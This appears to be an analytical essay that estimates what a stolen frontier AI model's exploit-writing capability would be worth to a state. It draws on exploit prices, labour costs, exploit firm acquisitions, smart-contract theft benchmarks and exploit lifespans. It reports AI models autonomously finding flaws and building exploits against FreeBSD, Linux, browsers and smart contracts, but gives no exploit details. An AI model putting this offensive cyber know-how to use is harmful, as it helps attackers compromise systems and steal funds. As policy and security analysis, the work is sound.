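On FreeBSD, a related operating system, the model did much better. With no human help after the initial request, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker on the internet complete control of certain file servers. The exploit is close to what an agency would buy, though Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the usual defences happened not to apply to this flaw.

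The model produced more exploits for Linux, but they were weaker. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four flaws into a working exploit, and all of these require the attacker to already have some access to the machine. The model also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way.

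People did some of the work on the browser exploits. In one case, the model built the first part of the attack on its own, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend the attack until a web page could take over a visitor's operating system. The resulting exploit chain is probably the most valuable item Anthropic has described.

The model also found a flaw in a hypervisor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud server. The model could crash the server but could not produce a working exploit. An exploit that crossed the boundary between customers could be worth a great deal to an intelligence agency.

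### What a finding costs

People sometimes describe the OpenBSD flaw as a "$20,000 bug", and Anthropic notes that the particular run that found it cost less than $50. Neither figure is the cost of finding a flaw. The thousand runs together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives

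$$\frac{20{,}000}{48} \approx 417 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20{,}000}{24} \approx 833$$

Each finding therefore cost, on average, at most about $417 to $833 in model usage fees. The average is lower if the bill was well under $20,000 or if there were more than 48 findings. The cost per vulnerability is higher if some findings were duplicates or had no bearing on security. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000, but Anthropic did not say how many flaws they found.

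To get from findings to something an attacker could use, Pesoli and colleagues add the later work to the bill and count only what survives. Let *G* be the cost of generating candidate reports, *V* the cost of checking them and *I* the cost of establishing whether the confirmed flaws are exploitable. If there are *n* candidates, a share *s* are real vulnerabilities, and a share *e* of those are exploitable, then each exploitable vulnerability costs

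$$\frac{G + V + I}{n \times s \times e}$$

As an invented example, suppose a search produces 100 candidate vulnerabilities, which cost $20,000 to generate, $10,000 to check and $30,000 to test for exploitability. If half are real and a fifth of those are exploitable, the search has found ten exploitable vulnerabilities for $60,000, or $6,000 each.

Pesoli and colleagues designed the model for defenders, who can stop once they know that a flaw is dangerous. A state has to go further and turn the result into something reliable. If that costs another *F* in total and a share *u* of the exploits survive, the cost of each usable exploit is

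$$c = \frac{G + V + I + F}{n \times s \times e \times u}$$

In the same example, suppose the finishing work costs another $80,000 and two of the ten exploits survive. The total is $140,000, or $70,000 per usable exploit, more than ten times the cost at the previous stage. Two of the three shares have no publicly available value that applies to a state's targets, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how misleading the cost of a finding can be.

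### What an exploit costs

Anthropic has published three costs for writing exploits. The first comes from work on Firefox with Opus 4.6. Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two exploits, or about $2,000 each. They concluded that finding a vulnerability costs about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

Making a usable browser exploit costs more than $2,000, because the $4,000 excludes the search for the flaws, which Anthropic had already found. Ben Asher and colleagues call the exploits crude and say they worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. The $4,000 also excludes the sandbox escape a real attack would need and any work to make the exploit reliable or hard to detect.

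The other two costs are for exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for the known Linux flaws. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other combined two flaws, took less than a day, and cost under $2,000. Both give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, but they need a permission that most hardened machines do not grant, and they would probably fail on a differently configured copy of Linux.

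Anthropic published these two because they best demonstrated the model's abilities, so they may not be typical. Including the failed attempts raises the cost per exploit. If each of the 40 attempts had cost $2,000, the total would have been $80,000, or less than $4,000 for each of the more than 20 successes. This estimate excludes the work of finding the flaws.

All of these costs are what a customer would pay. The launch page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), five times the price of Opus 4.6. A thief running a stolen copy would pay for computing power instead, which probably costs less than Anthropic charges, although the thief might run the model less efficiently.

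Labour could easily cost more than computing. If one specialist spends four weeks testing and repairing an exploit at $250 an hour, the top rate that Pesoli and colleagues assume, the labour costs $40,000 (160 hours × $250). That is 20 times the $2,000 computing bill for the more expensive Linux exploit. The four weeks are a guess, and a model that could test its own exploits against realistic targets would need less of the specialist's time. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers thought would have taken them weeks, but this comparison doesn't include the testing and repair that follow.

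The low success rates matter even more. Suppose finding a flaw costs $1,000 and trying to exploit it costs $2,000. Each usable exploit then costs $6,000 before labour if half of the attempts succeed, $30,000 if one in ten does, and $300,000 if one in a hundred does. The results so far are compatible with any of these rates, depending on the target. For remote attacks on Linux, the April searches produced no exploits, so we can't use them to set an upper limit on the cost.

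### Newer models

These figures go out of date quickly. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. In October 2026, Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's public count of findings combines all Claude models, so it does not show how much more the newer ones produce.

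OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI may have revised the wording since.

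The first criterion is close to the definition of a usable exploit. If Astra met it, the gap between test results and usable exploits is much smaller than it was in April. But the Critical designation alone does not show which criterion Astra met. Neither criterion requires a particular number of exploits, so a model could be Critical whether it produced 20 a year or 2,000.

### Usable exploits in a year

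One could estimate *N* by combining the published rates. Anthropic's May figures imply nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. These would yield about 680 exploits at ExploitGym's 17% and about 2,000 at ExploitBench's 51%. Neither number is a count of usable exploits, because both tests left out some defences. If one in a hundred of those exploits could be made usable, the total would be 7 to 20, and if half could, it would be 340 to 1,000.

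The rates also come from different software than the 3,900 vulnerabilities. Many of those vulnerabilities are in projects that no spy agency needs to attack, and the estimate leaves out closed products such as iPhones, which agencies most want to attack.

Extrapolating from Anthropic's first searches is no more reliable. In several weeks, a small team obtained nearly a dozen Linux exploits, the FreeBSD exploit and a few browser exploits. At that pace, it would obtain well over a hundred a year. But the team was searching code that had accumulated flaws for decades, and later searches may find fewer. The pace can also be uneven. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs in most months of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. A state might also do far better than Anthropic's team by assigning hundreds of people and concentrating on the targets it cares about.

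There is no defensible range for *N*, the number of usable exploits a model produces a year, because the share of confirmed vulnerabilities that become reliable exploits against defended targets is unknown. Estimates of *N* can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on the share assumed.

A valuation can still use scenarios. Ten usable exploits a year is a cautious assumption, since the private group in RAND's study managed about 15 a year without AI (207 in 14 years). Several hundred a year, comparable to the 100 to 600 that the NSA's 2013 budget could have bought, would require a high success rate on the last step and enough specialists to finish the work.

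## A first estimate of the model's worth at current prices

There is no reliable figure for how many exploits a model produces in a year, so the dollar estimates here assume a number and are only illustrative. They also hold prices fixed, although a state would probably value each additional exploit less.

Nobody appears to have published a valuation of a model by this method. Pesoli and colleagues come close, but they study what vulnerabilities cost and sell for, not what the model that finds them is worth. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks in dollars, but not their worth to the attacker. Its estimates all scale with a starting value of $500 billion, which has a roughly tenfold confidence interval, and the paper assumes that AI does not help defenders.

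### Output at market prices

The most direct approach is to multiply a year's output by a price. Suppose the model produces 20 exploits worth $162,500 each, 50 worth $500,000 each, or 100 worth $5 million each. These three cases come to $3.25 million, $25 million and $500 million a year. They run along the diagonal of this table, with the other combinations around them:

| Exploits per year | At $162,500 each | At $500,000 each | At $5 million each |
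|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **$3.25 million** | $10 million | $100 million |
| 50 | $8.1 million | **$25 million** | $250 million |
| 100 | $16.25 million | $50 million | **$500 million** |

The lowest price is the average Williams received per component, which may be too low for a complete exploit. But Ablon and Bogart reported in 2017 that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. The middle price is the contract price of Williams's last sale, and the highest is a broker's list price for a phone exploit chain.

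The largest total is about 150 times the smallest. Price varies by a factor of 31 and the number of exploits by a factor of 5, so price has the larger effect, partly because of the cases chosen. The test results are compatible with anything from about ten to a thousand usable exploits a year. Over that range, the number of exploits would vary by a factor of 100 and matter more than price.

The $500 million case is hard to defend because no developer has published evidence that a model can produce a hundred complete phone chains a year, and no known buyer spends that much money. The total is about 20 times what the NSA budgeted for buying vulnerabilities in 2013, and at least 14 times what Zerodium reportedly spent in a year around 2019.

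A mixed output is more plausible. Suppose that 3 of the 100 exploits are phone chains worth $5 million each and the other 97 are worth $162,500 each. The three chains would be worth $15 million, almost as much as the other 97 exploits combined ($15.8 million), for a total of $30.8 million. The number of top-end chains a model can make therefore matters even more to its valuation than the total number of exploits.

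The right price to use also depends on which state holds the model. DeSombre Bernsen writes that US procurement prioritizes accuracy, trust and stealth so highly that it may rely too much on expensive zero-days. China shortens its contract cycles and keeps using exploits after the flaws become public. A $5 million list price may therefore be closer to what the model would save an American agency than to what it would save a Chinese one.

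These annual totals leave out the production cost *c* and the lead time *T*. With a lead of half a year and the invented cost of $70,000 per usable exploit from the earlier example, the lowest case becomes

$$20 \times (\$162{,}500 - \$70{,}000) \times 0.5 = \$925{,}000$$

The other two become $10.75 million and $246.5 million. Production cost greatly reduces the lowest value but barely changes the highest. If each usable exploit cost $300,000 to produce, as it might when only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a state that could buy similar exploits for $162,500 would lose money by running the model.

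A buyer already pays for the whole period in which an exploit is likely to work, so multiplying the totals by an exploit's lifespan of 6.9 years would count that period twice.

### What it would cost to hire people instead

A state that could hire exploit developers might value the model by the wages it saves. Ablon and Bogart provide the figures for a rough calculation. They assume a salary of $150,000, based on job advertisements and conversations with people in the trade, and add 40% for the employer's other costs. That makes $210,000 a year, or about $805 per working day. Finding a flaw takes 30 days on average and writing the exploit takes a median of 22 days, which together contain about 37 working days. The labour for one exploit then costs

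$$37.18 \times \$804.60 \approx \$29{,}915$$

This figure is too low, because Ablon and Bogart did not include the time developers spend on searches that find nothing or on exploits that never work. At 37 working days each, a developer would finish seven exploits a year. One team told them that each of its researchers delivers about four, which raises the cost per exploit to $52,500.

The records of BUSBY, the private group in RAND's study, suggest an even higher cost per exploit. They list 204 exploits by 21 researchers whose recorded careers averaged 3.85 years, or about 2.5 exploits per researcher per year. At the same salary, each exploit would cost about $83,000. The true cost was probably somewhat lower, because BUSBY withheld some exploits from the study.

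The salary is also about ten years old. It was generous then, since one developer told Ablon and Bogart that experienced people often earned $120,000 to $140,000, but pay has probably risen since. The cost is proportional to salary, so an assumed salary of $300,000 would double it. The difficulty of the target can matter even more. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said the whole job could take up to eighteen months for a widely used product, which comes to $315,000 for one person at RAND's salary.

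| Basis for the cost | Per exploit | 20 a year | 50 a year | 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's estimate, without failures | $29,915 | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Four exploits per researcher per year | $52,500 | $1.05 million | $2.6 million | $5.25 million |
| The same, with salaries doubled | $105,000 | $2.1 million | $5.25 million | $10.5 million |
| Eighteen months of work per exploit | $315,000 | $6.3 million | $15.75 million | $31.5 million |

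Even the highest figure, $31.5 million for 100 difficult exploits, is about a sixteenth of their value at a list price of $5 million each. Some of the difference comes from costs the table leaves out, such as test equipment, office space and the labour for chains that need a team. But if states could hire all the developers they wanted at these salaries, they would have little reason to pay brokers so much more.

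The likely explanation is that good exploit developers are scarce. Three of BUSBY's 21 researchers produced 45% of the 204 exploits, while six produced only one each. An agency that hires 25 people at the average salary therefore can't count on 100 exploits a year. It also has to keep replacing them, since BUSBY researchers who produced more than one exploit had recorded careers averaging only about four and a half years.

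A stolen model would not save all of these wages, because a state would still need specialists to test and finish what the model produces. But it might save other work that the table leaves out. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an essay on exploit pricing, claims that within 12 to 18 months of a chain going into service against a well-defended target, maintaining it will have cost more than finding the flaws and writing it. This is plausible given one of Williams's contracts, which priced support at $10,000 a month. A year of support at that rate costs $120,000, more than twice the $52,500 it might cost to make an ordinary exploit. If a model could do most of the repairs, the wages saved on new exploits would understate its worth.

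### What buyers have paid for exploit firms

A third approach is to use the prices buyers have paid for whole companies that make exploits or spyware. In July 2018 the US defence contractor L3 Technologies agreed to buy Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, which it merged to form Trenchant, where Williams later worked. Censer (2018), in *L3 Technologies to acquire two information security businesses*, put the combined price at about $200 million, plus up to about $32 million in L3 shares if the firms' later sales were high enough.

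L3 expected Trenchant to add about $65 million to its sales in 2019, according to its announcement, *L3 Strengthens Intelligence Collection and Surveillance Capabilities With Cyber Acquisitions*. L3 also said that the price, without the extra shares, was about seven times Trenchant's expected 2019 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Dividing $200 million by seven gives earnings of about $29 million.

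Williams estimated that two stolen tools had cost Trenchant about $35 million, more than half of the sales that L3 expected for all of 2019. His estimate is more believable if he meant sales lost over several years, or if Trenchant had grown a lot since then.

The price of Paragon, an Israeli spyware maker, is less certain. The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought it in 2024, and The Record's *American private equity firm buys Israeli spyware company Paragon* notes that Israeli newspapers disagreed about the terms. Calcalist's *Spyware startup Paragon acquired for up to $900M by investment firm AE* reported an initial payment of $500 million, with more to follow if Paragon met targets for growth and profit. Globes' *US private equity firm AE to buy cyberattack co Paragon* put the initial payment at $450 million. Both gave a maximum of $900 million, and AE declined to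 comment. The initial payment is the better measure of what AE thought the company was worth, because Paragon's owners might never receive the rest.

| | Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, 2018 | Paragon, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial price | about $200 million | $450–500 million |
| Maximum price | about $232 million | about $900 million |
| Expected yearly sales | about $65 million | not public |
| Implied yearly earnings | about $29 million | not public |

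These prices cover much more than exploits, and a thief who copies model weights gets none of the rest. Linchpin Labs also developed software and provided IT security services. Paragon's main product, Graphite, is a finished surveillance system that, according to Calcalist, can get into messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. The buyers also acquired customers, reputations and experienced staff. L3 expected to spend money persuading employees to stay, which suggests it thought the firms would be worth much less without them.

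Keeping such people may take more than a good salary. Globes reported that Paragon's 400 employees would share 20% of the initial $450 million, an average of $225,000 each. Not all of them wrote exploits, and the payment was made only once, but the average exceeds the full yearly cost of a developer in RAND's calculation. The replacement costs in the previous table may therefore be too low for states that compete with such firms for staff.

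The company prices also cover a longer period than the value of a stolen model does. L3 paid seven years' worth of Trenchant's expected earnings because it hoped the firm would keep finding new exploits indefinitely. A stolen model with a six-month lead gives its thief an advantage for only that long. In six months, Trenchant would have earned about $14 million from sales of about $33 million. The sales figure is closer to what customers would save if they got everything Trenchant sells for free, and the earnings figure is closer to what would remain after paying for the work.

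Both figures are high estimates of the model's worth, because they assume that it could replace everything Trenchant's staff do and that one state would otherwise have paid the full cost that several allied governments share. The same calculation can't be done with Paragon's price, because the company's earnings are not public.

### Stealing money directly

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and transfer cryptocurrency without anyone approving each transaction. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money. The attacker needs no broker or buyer, so the flaw can be valued by the amount available to steal instead of an exploit price.

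Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this to measure AI models in dollars. Their test, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model receives a contract's source code and a simulated copy of the blockchain from just before the attack. It has an hour to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The test converts the stolen cryptocurrency to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

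Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on an updated version with 12 exploits that became public after 1 January 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have learned about them in training. Cheng and colleagues report that the model exploited all 12 contracts when given eight attempts at each, taking a simulated $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. A state that could already use a model as good as the second one would have gained only about $15 million more by stealing Mythos Preview.

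The $35 million is revenue, not profit. Real attackers had already shown that these 12 contracts were vulnerable, so Anthropic did not have to pay to search thousands of sound contracts for them. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tried such a search in October 2025 with two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They narrowed more than nine million recent contracts to 2,849 that were actively traded, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. Each model found two unknown flaws, worth a simulated $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

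Newer models would presumably do much better, but they could not take more than the contracts hold. In an earlier test on 2025 attacks, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money the models could steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that the amount depended mainly on how much a contract held and hardly at all on how complicated its code was. Twelve contracts are therefore too few to predict what a thief would make the following year.

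Others may also get to the money first. While the researchers were trying to arrange a rescue of the funds exposed by one flaw, someone else independently recovered the money and returned it to its owners. An attacker exploited the other flaw four days after the model found it and took about $1,000. A thief with a stolen model would likewise have had to exploit the 12 contracts in Anthropic's test before the real attackers did.

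For a state that funds itself by stealing cryptocurrency, the amount stolen is a more natural measure of the model's worth than an exploit price. North Korea is the clearest example. The FBI has blamed it for stealing about $620 million in 2022 from Ronin, a network built for an online game, and about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from the exchange Bybit. Such a state can spend the proceeds once it has laundered them, so the victims' loss is a fair guide to its gain, which is rarely true of espionage.

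Even for North Korea, the fit is only partial. The Ronin attackers obtained private keys that authorised transfers, and the Bybit attackers tampered with the wallet software the exchange used to approve them. SCONE-bench leaves out attacks that depend on stolen keys or on deceiving people. A capable model might help with such attacks, for instance by breaking into a developer's computer, but the benchmark does not test that. The benchmark's $35 million is about 2% of the amount stolen from Bybit.

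Most other states would want the model for reasons that have little to do with this measure. An intelligence agency can't use a flaw in a smart contract to read a foreign minister's messages. A rich state would also risk sanctions and retaliation for an amount tiny compared with its budget.

### Comparing the four estimates

To make the four estimates easier to compare, this table uses a six-month lead for the first three, before subtracting the cost of running the model and finishing its exploits. The cryptocurrency figure is the benchmark result, which covers attacks over less than five months.

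| Approach | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices | $1.6 million, $12.5 million or $250 million | The state would otherwise have bought every exploit |
| Replacement cost | $0.3–16 million | The state could hire enough skilled developers |
| Exploit firm's earnings or sales | $14–33 million | The model replaces the whole firm |
| Cryptocurrency theft | $35 million | The state reaches the contracts first and keeps the money |

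The first three figures are different ways of valuing much the same output, so adding them together would be double counting. The theft proceeds could be added for a state that both spies and steals, if it had enough computing power and staff for both.

A model saves a state only what its cheapest alternative would have cost. If the state could really hire people to make 100 exploits for $5.25 million a year, a broker's price of $50 million for them would not matter. Replacement cost is therefore the better estimate for a state with plenty of skilled developers, and market prices are better for one that has money but lacks developers. For a state that can neither hire developers nor find a willing broker, the model could be worth more than either figure.

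The three estimates for exploits range from about $300,000 to $33 million, excluding the $250 million case, which assumes an output that nobody has demonstrated. The lowest values use labour costs that exclude failed searches, so a range of about $1 million to a few tens of millions seems more reasonable. All three estimates are proportional to the lead time, so a state that would need two years to get an equally good model by other means would gain four times as much on the same assumptions.

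## How plentiful exploits and rival models change the estimate

The estimates so far assume that the hundredth exploit of the year is worth as much as the first, that exploits last as long as they did before AI, and that a state without the stolen model has nothing similar to use. Relaxing these assumptions mostly lowers the model's estimated value, though shorter exploit lives can raise it in one situation.

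### How many exploits a state can use

A model that made 300 usable exploits a year would produce $150 million worth at $500,000 each. That is six times the NSA's known budget for buying vulnerabilities in 2013, so their full market value probably overstates what the model would save.

Attackers also seem to use fewer zero-days than they could get. Google's threat researchers counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities doubled between January and August 2026. At 11 a month, the attackers Google detected would together use about 132 zero-days a year, less than half of what our hypothetical model produces. Careful spies escape detection, so the real number is higher. The newsletter article *Examine Your Assumptions*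 puts the August count at 22, so the number may also be rising.

Using an exploit takes people to choose a target, run the operation and read the data collected. Attackers may also have cheaper ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 data, which show that attackers gained access through stolen or abused credentials in 22% of breaches and through vulnerabilities in 20%. If an agency can get a ministry's passwords by phishing, another exploit against the same ministry saves it only the cost of the phishing.

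The simplest way to model this is to let each further exploit be worth a fixed share *q* of the one before. If the first is worth *P*, then *n* exploits are worth

$$P + Pq + Pq^2 + \dots + Pq^{n-1} = P\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

Suppose the first exploit is worth $500,000 and each later one is worth 5% less than the one before, a rate chosen only for illustration. Fifty exploits are then worth $9.2 million, compared with $25 million in the fixed-price estimate. Another 50 add only $0.7 million, and the total stays below $10 million however many exploits the model finds.

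How steeply the value of each additional exploit should fall depends on how long exploits keep working. A state that wants permanent access to 20 products needs about three new exploits a year if they last 6.9 years on average, and 80 a year if they last three months. A supply of 80 a year would far exceed its needs in the first case and only just meet them in the second.

### Whether prices will fall

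Market prices determine how much a stolen model saves a state, even one that would never sell an exploit. If brokers' prices halve, so does the saving, although each exploit gives the same access as before.

Some people expect exploit prices to collapse. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* puts the new price of an elite researcher's attention at ε, meaning close to zero. It argues that a leading model already encodes how the parts of a large program fit together and every documented class of flaw, so expert attention, which used to go mainly to famous targets, becomes cheap enough to use on obscure ones. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* adds that cheaper zero-days could bring new spyware firms into the market and reduce demand, because states could build their own tools.

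The cost of searching has fallen. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July and another for $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, and it knew there was a flaw to find. The $4 covers only finding that flaw and leaves out the cost of all the searches that turn up nothing.

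Stronger evidence comes from the security firm XBOW, which used a public OpenAI model to build a three-flaw Chrome exploit chain in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The chain let the firm run its own code on Windows. Crowdfense has publicly offered up to $3 million for Chrome exploits, and $1.5 million for a chain on desktop computers, according to Pesoli and colleagues. These prices look hard to sustain if specialists can make such a chain in a week with a model that anyone can pay for.

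Writing for AISLE, a company that sells an AI tool for finding flaws, Vlcek makes the opposite case in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. He accepts that easy discoveries have lost their value, because everyone who asks the same few models the same question gets the same flaws, and nobody has exclusive access to them. But he thinks this makes the remaining flaws more valuable, and that each better model exposes a new set of hard ones. His main evidence is that the highest broker price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, while automated tools kept improving.

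That price history is weaker evidence than he suggests. Crowdfense was already offering $9 million in 2024, two years before the models in question, and the prices are advertised maximums. They show that older tools did not push down the top offers, but they are little help in predicting how Mythos Preview or its rivals will affect those offers.

Pesoli and colleagues also expect the hardest chains to keep their value. They argue that an exploit's price depends on what the buyer can do with it, how scarce and exclusive it is, the legal risk and the available substitutes. In their view, lower production costs affect the price only by increasing supply. The argument is sensible, but their cost model leaves out supply and demand, so their forecast of separate price tiers rests on judgement.

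Both camps think that easy flaws will become nearly worthless, but they disagree about whether hard exploit chains will stay beyond the reach of widely available models. XBOW's result supports those who expect prices to fall, at least for Chrome. Zero-click iPhone attacks, which fetch the highest prices, are a different problem.

Actual prices from 2026 are scarce, and the best data come from the criminal market. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that the Russian security firm BI.ZONE found exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, while zero-days for corporate equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. Prices had remained stable.

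According to BI.ZONE, criminals still had to buy from specialists because known AI tools could not yet write a working exploit to order. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security firm Forescout tested 50 models and found that half could produce working exploits on their own. Those exploits may have been too simple to replace the ones criminals buy. If so, steady prices in August 2026 may mean only that the better models had not yet reached this market.

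Nobody has documented a fall in the price of working exploits, and the bug bounty changes also suggest that prices for full exploit chains have not fallen. But the public prices from the government market predate Mythos Preview, so a valuation should test a lower price without assuming that prices have fallen.

### How quickly others find the same flaws

After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights. The developer and its partners can run the model on the software the thief is attacking, and the thief loses each flaw they get patched. The old rediscovery rates came from people who searched with different skills and tools, so those rates may be far too low when both sides run the same model.

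Maintainers of open-source software have seen many more duplicate reports of flaws since AI arrived. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reports that independent groups using AI models are sending in the same flaws during the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once. Herr and colleagues found a rate of 12.7% across the four projects they studied in 2017. Bagnall's figure is an impression from one project, but it suggests an increase.

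The most striking case is a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. *Examine Your Assumptions* says that the code had been in PHP for more than a decade, and that one group found the flaw with an OpenAI model and another with a Google model. If that account is right, rival models can find the same flaw, and the fact that people missed a flaw for ten years is no longer a strong sign that it will stay hidden.

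Lbath and colleagues also examined public vulnerability records. Among flaws of known age, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Multiplying RAND's hazard rate by the same factors would cut the mean life of an exploit from 6.9 years to between 8 and 14 months. This is only a rough estimate, because the age is known for only a small share of records outside the Linux kernel, and most of these flaws would never have become usable exploits.

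Zero-days for sale to criminals offer a different test. BI.ZONE looked at advertisements from January to October 2026 and could check 70% of them against public records. By November, 77% of those still had no public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). If the advertisements were spread evenly over the ten months, a constant hazard rate predicts the following:

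| Mean life | Share still secret in November |
|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 94% |
| About 1.5 years | 77% |
| 3 months | 29% |

The result fits a mean life of about a year and a half, close to the 521 days for exploits that BUSBY built from purchased flaws. Fraudulent sellers may have inflated the 77%, since nobody can publish a flaw that does not exist, but a three-month life still looks too short for this market as a whole.

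Slow patching helps explain why. Lbath and colleagues report that in every year from 2016 to 2026, vendors took a median of 96 to 119 days to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and passes them to vendors. A thief's exploit could therefore keep working for more than three months after someone else had reported the flaw. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the findings that a security firm checked before Anthropic sent them, but only 5% of those Anthropic sent without outside review. Chrome fixes flaws much faster, taking a median of 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system.

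### Do different systems find different flaws?

Vlcek claims that different analysis engines barely overlap in what they find in the same code. If he is right, the developer's searches would put few of the thief's exploits at risk. He gives no figures, but independent tests partly support his claim.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. Scanning the same code repeatedly found more flaws, and dividing the same number of scans among different models found more still, because the models missed different flaws. The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, so it did not measure whether they would have looked in those files on their own. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents that coordinated their search and a group whose agents worked separately found surprisingly few of the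 same flaws. Someone who stole a model and organised the search differently could therefore find flaws that its developer missed.

But overlap can also be small because neither system has searched for long. Suppose a program contains 1,000 equally findable flaws and two systems each find 100 at random. The systems will share about ten, even if they are identical. If each searches long enough to find 900, they will share about 810. Overlap that is low in a short test may therefore grow as the developer keeps searching.

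We can add the developer's search to RAND's hazard rate. If *s* is the share of the thief's flaws that the developer and its partners would find and get patched within a year, and they work at a steady pace, then

$$\lambda = 0.145 - \ln(1 - s)$$

The mean life falls to 1.8 years if *s* is a third, and to about five months if *s* is 90%. To reduce it to three months, the developer and its partners would have to remove about 98% of the thief's flaws within a year. That might be possible for Firefox, whose maker runs the model and fixes the flaws it finds. It seems implausible for a neglected open-source library or a firewall whose maker has no access to the model.

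d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, has a name for exploits that face this risk. A half-day is still technically a zero-day, but it is in software that leading AI models examine so heavily that the buyer should expect a short life. She is the chief executive of Margin Research, a firm that works on vulnerability research. For a brief period, she argues, a half-day is as useful as any other zero-day. After that, the buyer may find that a rival has it or that the maker has patched it.

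In the survival formula, a half-day has the same yearly use value as an ordinary zero-day but a higher hazard rate, so its price is lower. d'Antoine expects supply to swing quickly between too much and too little. She warns that a buyer may end up with a redundant exploit because customers usually cannot inspect one before paying. She does not measure how long half-days last, but her idea supports assigning different lifespans to different targets, with the shortest for the popular software that models search most.

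### When shorter lives make the model worth more

Spy agencies usually want lasting access to a target, which may take several exploits over time. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that a government contract pays the seller to maintain access when the exploit chain stops working. The Atlantic Council notes that NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and moved from one to the next as companies patched them. A stolen model could supply new exploits to replace the patched ones.

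Take a chain that costs $5 million and has a mean life of 6.9 years. With a discount rate of 10%, the survival formula implies that a buyer who pays its full worth expects a yearly net use value of

$$\$5\text{ million} \times (0.145 + 0.10) = \$1.22\text{ million}$$

Now suppose that shared models cut the mean life to three months, so that λ is 4. The access is still worth $1.22 million a year, but a buyer would pay only

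$$\frac{\$1.22\text{ million}}{4 + 0.10} = \$0.30\text{ million}$$

for one exploit. The state would have to buy four of these a year on average, where it used to buy one every 6.9 years. A machine that supplies the replacements saves λ times the price:

| | Mean life of 6.9 years | Mean life of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one exploit | $5 million | $0.30 million |
| Replacements per year | 0.145 | 4 |
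| Yearly saving on replacements | $0.72 million | $1.19 million |

The price of an exploit falls by 94%, while the yearly saving from owning the model rises by 65%. A state can buy a long-lived exploit once, but it has to keep paying to replace short-lived ones. The saving cannot exceed the $1.22 million a year that the access is worth.

This result requires replacements to be nearly free. If each costs *c*, the yearly saving is λ(*P* − *c*). With the invented cost of $70,000 from the earlier example, the saving still rises, from $0.71 million to $0.91 million. Above about $122,000 per replacement, shorter lives reduce the saving, and above about $300,000 the state would do better to buy. The first threshold is much lower for the Williams-type exploit that sells for $500,000. If its mean life falls from 521 days to three months, the saving rises only when a replacement costs less than about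 $12,000.

Replacement also has to be immediate. If the model and its operators need a month to find each new way in, a state whose exploits last three months will have access only three quarters of the time. And the example assumes that buyers pay the full use value, so the model saves less if competition among sellers pushes prices below that.

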